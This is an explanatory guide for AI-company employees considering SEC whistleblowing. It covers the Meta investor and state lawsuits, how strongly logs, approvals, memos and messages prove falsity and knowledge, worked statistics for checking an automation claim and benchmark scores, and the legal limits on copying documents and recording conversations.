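The judge considered the speakers' knowledge separately. Mosseri had said that research on Instagram and teenage girls found only small effects, some positive and some negative. The judge found that the investors had adequately alleged that this was false, because Meta had extensive research showing harm. Yet she dismissed the claims against Mosseri because the complaint didn't show that he had seen that research. The fact that all employees could look it up was not enough. But she inferred that Zuckerberg and two other executives knew about the research, because they had discussed it in public.

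The investors say Meta's shares fell by $16.78 after Haugen gave a television interview in October 2021. *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by their lawyers, BLB&G, describes the case as in discovery, when each side must hand over documents. In December 2025 the investors asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of all affected shareholders, according to MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025).

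#### The states' lawsuit

A group of states sued Meta in 2023 under consumer-protection and children's privacy laws, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about how addictive its platforms were. By 2026 they had obtained Meta's emails and questioned Zuckerberg under oath. Meta argued that what some employees believed did not show what the people making its public statements knew. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge cited a 2019 email about problematic use of Facebook, sent to Zuckerberg and copied to Mosseri, and Zuckerberg's testimony that Meta knew such use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

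In 2024 the investors could not connect Mosseri to the research on teenagers, but in 2026 the states had an email about addictive use with his name on it. The two cases involved different laws, and the states' case had reached a later stage, but they show how a single email can help connect an executive to a problem. An employee who knows that such an email exists can tell the SEC who it was sent to and when.

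The trial began on August 18, 2026, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. A court order will also bar Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The judge approved the deal the same day it was reached, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The states had also sued over the design of the platforms and the use of children's data, so the sum does not show how much of the settlement was for the misleading statements. The settlement also does not entitle Haugen to an SEC award.

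### How strong each kind of record is

At an AI company, the records that best show a statement was false are often poor evidence of who knew it was false. The table ranks the main kinds of records by overall usefulness, though a particular message can be more useful than a particular log.

| Record | Shows the statement was false | Shows the speaker knew | Innocent explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
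| Test results and logs | Strong | Weak | A different model version, or a later test |
| Launch approvals | Fairly strong | Strong if the speaker signed | Staff met the outstanding conditions before release |
| Board slides | Moderate | Strong for those who attended | The slide simplified the facts or was out of date |
| Risk memos | Moderate | Depends on who received them | Colleagues considered the warning and reasonably disagreed |
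| Messages | Often weak | Strong if the speaker replied | A joke, a guess or missing context |
| Drafts of a model report | Moderate | Moderate | The editor corrected an error or changed a definition |
| An employee's memory | Weak alone | Sometimes the only evidence | A mistaken date or detail |

Logs come first because a computer records events as they happen, before anyone is thinking about a lawsuit. But a developer may test several versions of a model before releasing one. If the log shows that the third version failed a safety test and the company released the fifth, the failure may be irrelevant. The employee therefore needs the version numbers of both the tested model and the released one. She also needs the last test result before the company's statement. If the model failed on March 1 and passed on March 9, and the chief executive praised its results on March 10, the earlier failure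 proves little.

A launch approval is evidence of what the person who signed it knew. If the chief executive signed a form marked "network-attack test not completed", she could hardly claim she did not know. The form might also have been marked "complete before release", in which case the employee should find out whether the test was completed in time. Board slides can show what directors learned and when, particularly if the minutes list who attended. But slides tend to reduce a long test report to a coloured box, so the report itself is better evidence of what was true.

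Risk memos vary more in how much they prove, because some state facts and others make predictions. A statement like "The model broke into 14 of 20 test networks" is a fact that should be traceable to a supporting log. The company may have had good reasons to reject a prediction such as "This model could be used to attack a bank."

Messages are easy to misread, but they can show who had heard a warning. One Meta employee wrote that "IG [Instagram] is a drug", which is a colourful opinion about the product. The same employee added that Mosseri "freaked out" when dopamine came up in a review, and the judge in the states' case cited the message as evidence of what Mosseri knew.

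Drafts of a model report can show that a fact was removed before publication. Suppose a draft says that a model gave useful help with a weapon in 12 of 40 attempts, and the published report says it "rarely" helped. The edit history may show who changed the sentence, and it may include a comment that explains why, such as "graders marked nine of these wrongly, see rerun". An employee who sends the draft without looking for such a comment could waste everyone's time.

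Memory is the weakest evidence of a number, but it can be valuable evidence of a conversation. If the head of safety warned the chief executive in a corridor, the only evidence may be the memory of a colleague who heard it. A note the colleague writes that evening, with the date and the words she remembers, is more convincing than an account she gives three years later.

### A claim that 95 percent of orders need no human

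Suppose a start-up sells software that takes restaurant orders by phone. On March 10 its chief executive tells venture capital funds that "95 percent of orders need no human". An engineer whose job includes checking the system's quality has randomly sampled 400 of February's 100,000 orders. According to the logs, a person stepped in on 72 of those 400.

The automated share of the sample is:

(400 − 72) ÷ 400 = 82%

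A different sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the result tends to vary by chance:

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 82 percent, so it runs from about 78 to 86 percent. If the engineer drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true share.

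The claimed figure is far outside the interval. If it were correct, she would expect about 20 orders with human help in a sample of 400. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 30, and 72 would be practically impossible. If the sample was fair, the statement was false for February.

A smaller sample might not have proved a discrepancy. If she had checked 20 orders and found human help in two, the automated share would have been 90 percent, below the company's claim. But even if the system handled 95 percent of all orders alone, about one in four samples of 20 orders would include at least two with human help.

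#### Whether the sample was fair

The calculation assumes that every order had the same chance of selection. If the engineer took her 400 orders from a list of customer complaints, she would overestimate the share that needed human help, and a sample of 4,000 from the same list would be just as misleading. If she took them all from a weekend when the system had a fault, the result would describe only that weekend. She should decide what counts as human help before she looks at the orders, and keep a record of how she chose them.

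The company's best reply would probably concern that definition. Suppose that in 50 of the 72 orders, a person only approved the payment after a fraud check and did nothing to the order itself. If "need no human" refers to taking the order, only 22 orders needed help:

(400 − 22) ÷ 400 = 94.5%

The new interval is about 92 to 97 percent, which includes the claimed 95 percent. So, based on the same logs, the claim is false under one definition and true under the other. The definition hardly mattered at Nate, where the alleged automation rate was close to zero, but here the engineer should look for a definition in the investor slides, or for an older slide that counted payment checks as human help.

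#### What the sample cannot show

The sample is not evidence of what the chief executive knew. She may never have seen it, and her staff may have told her the figure was 95 percent. A dashboard email she received on March 8 that gave the figure as 82 percent would be much better evidence, especially if she replied. If she never opened the email, the SEC might have a case for negligence.

It also doesn't show that investors would care, which depends partly on what the human help costs. Suppose the company earns 50 cents an order before paying for help, or $50,000 a month, and each order that needs a person costs $2 extra. At the claimed rate, people would help with 5,000 orders a month, costing $10,000 and leaving $40,000. At the measured rate, they would help with 18,000, costing $36,000 and leaving $14,000. The true profit would be 65 percent lower than the claimed rate implies, which would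 matter to almost any investor.

If a person's help with an order cost five cents, the monthly cost would rise only from $250 to $900. The company could then argue that the difference was unimportant, but investors might still care if they were paying for technology that could grow without more staff.

For the last part, the engineer does not need to know who invested. With the funds' names and the date of the presentation, the SEC could find out whether the funds bought shares afterwards.

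### A claim about a benchmark score

A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, so it is harder to check than whether an order needed a person, which is clear once everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose a developer tells investors that its model "scores 90 percent on a leading science test", and an employee finds an internal result of 81 percent from the same week. The company may have obtained both results honestly. In one test, the model may have had more time to reason, access to a search engine or several attempts at each question.

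Extra attempts can make a large difference. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of getting it right at least once in three attempts is:

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

The real gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Even so, a gap of nine points could come from this setting alone.

In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark, measured about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of the problems. The released model was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap alone therefore did not show that the first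 figure was false.

Selective reporting can lead investors to overestimate a model even when the published scores are real. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. Its score will vary between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result, that result will average about 84 percent, which is too high for an investor who takes it as typical. Testing the model on 12 benchmarks and publishing only the four best results can have a similar effect.

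To prove that such a claim is misleading, the SEC would need to show what investors understood it to mean. It helps the developer's defence that many people in the industry know companies choose favourable settings. An employee's evidence is stronger if the company stated the test conditions in the claim. For example, "90 percent on the first attempt, without tools" is false if the settings file shows that the model had three attempts and a search engine. A comparison with a competitor can also be misleading if the developer gave its own model three attempts and the competitor's model one, without disclosing it.

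The most useful records would be the settings file, a list of every run and any message about which result to publish. A message such as "use run 7, the others are below the competition" would show that the choice was deliberate. But if the slide had a footnote reading "best of ten runs", the message would not prove that investors were misled.

A developer may also have trained its model on the test questions, so that the model can reproduce the answers. This often happens by accident, because popular benchmarks circulate online. The score would be accurate but would be a poor measure of how the model performs on new questions. An employee would have a much better case if training records showed that someone had added the answers on purpose, or if executives kept advertising the score after staff had told them about the problem.

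### Legal limits on gathering evidence

An employee often does not need to copy anything. She can tell the SEC that a test report exists, who wrote it, who received it and where the company stores it, and the agency can demand a copy. But the tip may look less convincing without the document, and somebody could delete the file before the SEC obtains it, even though destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime.

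#### Legal advice and trade secrets

A company's communications with its lawyers to get legal advice are generally privileged, which means the company can keep them confidential. The privilege belongs to the company, so an employee cannot waive it on her own. The SEC's limit on awards for privileged information usually applies even to employees who are not lawyers. Privileged material can also complicate an investigation, because the SEC may need separate staff to remove it before investigators read the rest.

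Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a company and its lawyers but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981). An engineer who ran a failed test can report the result even if she also emailed it to the legal department, but she should leave out the lawyers' reply. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary business email does not automatically make it privileged, and the privilege does not cover advice a company sought in order to commit fraud. Because these questions are difficult, an employee should let her own lawyer decide what to send.

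Most of an AI developer's test results and methods are probably trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover a social media post or a conversation with a journalist, and it does not excuse breaking into a computer system to get the information.

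The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken documents from its office and given them to his lawyer. Loftus asked a federal judge in Massachusetts to dismiss the case because of the immunity. The judge refused because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or whether Loftus would use them to report a violation. The judge also ordered him to hand them over in the meantime.

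#### Rulings on employees who copied documents

Courts have usually looked at how much an employee took and why. Mary Cafasso, who worked for a division of the defence company General Dynamics, copied almost 11 gigabytes of files, or tens of thousands of pages, before suing it for defrauding the government. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The court left open whether whistleblowers might have an exception to such agreements, but said they would have to justify why removing the documents was reasonably necessary. Cafasso had taken far too many documents to justify it. The decision matters to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies are based in California, which the Ninth Circuit covers.

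Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, an online bank in San Diego, took documents to support his reports to regulators. The bank sued him for breaching his confidentiality agreement, among other things. In 2017 a federal judge allowed him to keep arguing that enforcing the agreement against a whistleblower would be contrary to public policy. The judge left the question of whether he had taken only what he reasonably needed for later in the case.

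In another decision that favoured an employee, a Labor Department appeals board in 2011 revived Matthew Vannoy's retaliation complaint against the chemical company Celanese. Vannoy had sent company documents, some containing colleagues' personal information, to the federal tax agency's whistleblower programme. The board told the judge to examine whether the documents were the kind of information Congress had wanted whistleblowers to provide.

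Haugen copied documents on a scale closer to Cafasso's. Her lawyer told CBS News that the Dodd-Frank Act protected her from lawsuits, but no court appears to have tested this claim in her case. It is unclear how far the Act's ban on retaliation protects the copying itself. Giving documents to the press is riskier still. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two Boeing auditors who spoke to a newspaper.

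An employee of an AI company is therefore in a stronger legal position if she takes three relevant pages than if she takes an entire shared drive. She has no reason to take model weights, customers' data or instructions for making a weapon, since a test log can prove that a statement was false without them. The SEC will not count information towards a whistleblower's award if a court finds that she obtained it by breaking criminal law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to open a file does not violate the main federal computer-crime law merely by opening it for a forbidden purpose. That ruling does not protect someone who uses a colleague's password.

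Secretly recording a confidential conversation is generally a crime in California, which requires everyone's consent. New York requires the consent of only one participant, who can be the person recording. On a video call between the two states, following California's rule is safest.

An employee should contact a lawyer from her own phone and a personal account, because her employer may be able to read messages on its devices. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, keeps a list of lawyers who handle such cases, often for free, and Ganz and Koch direct AI staff to it. The employee should speak to a lawyer before she downloads any files or resigns.
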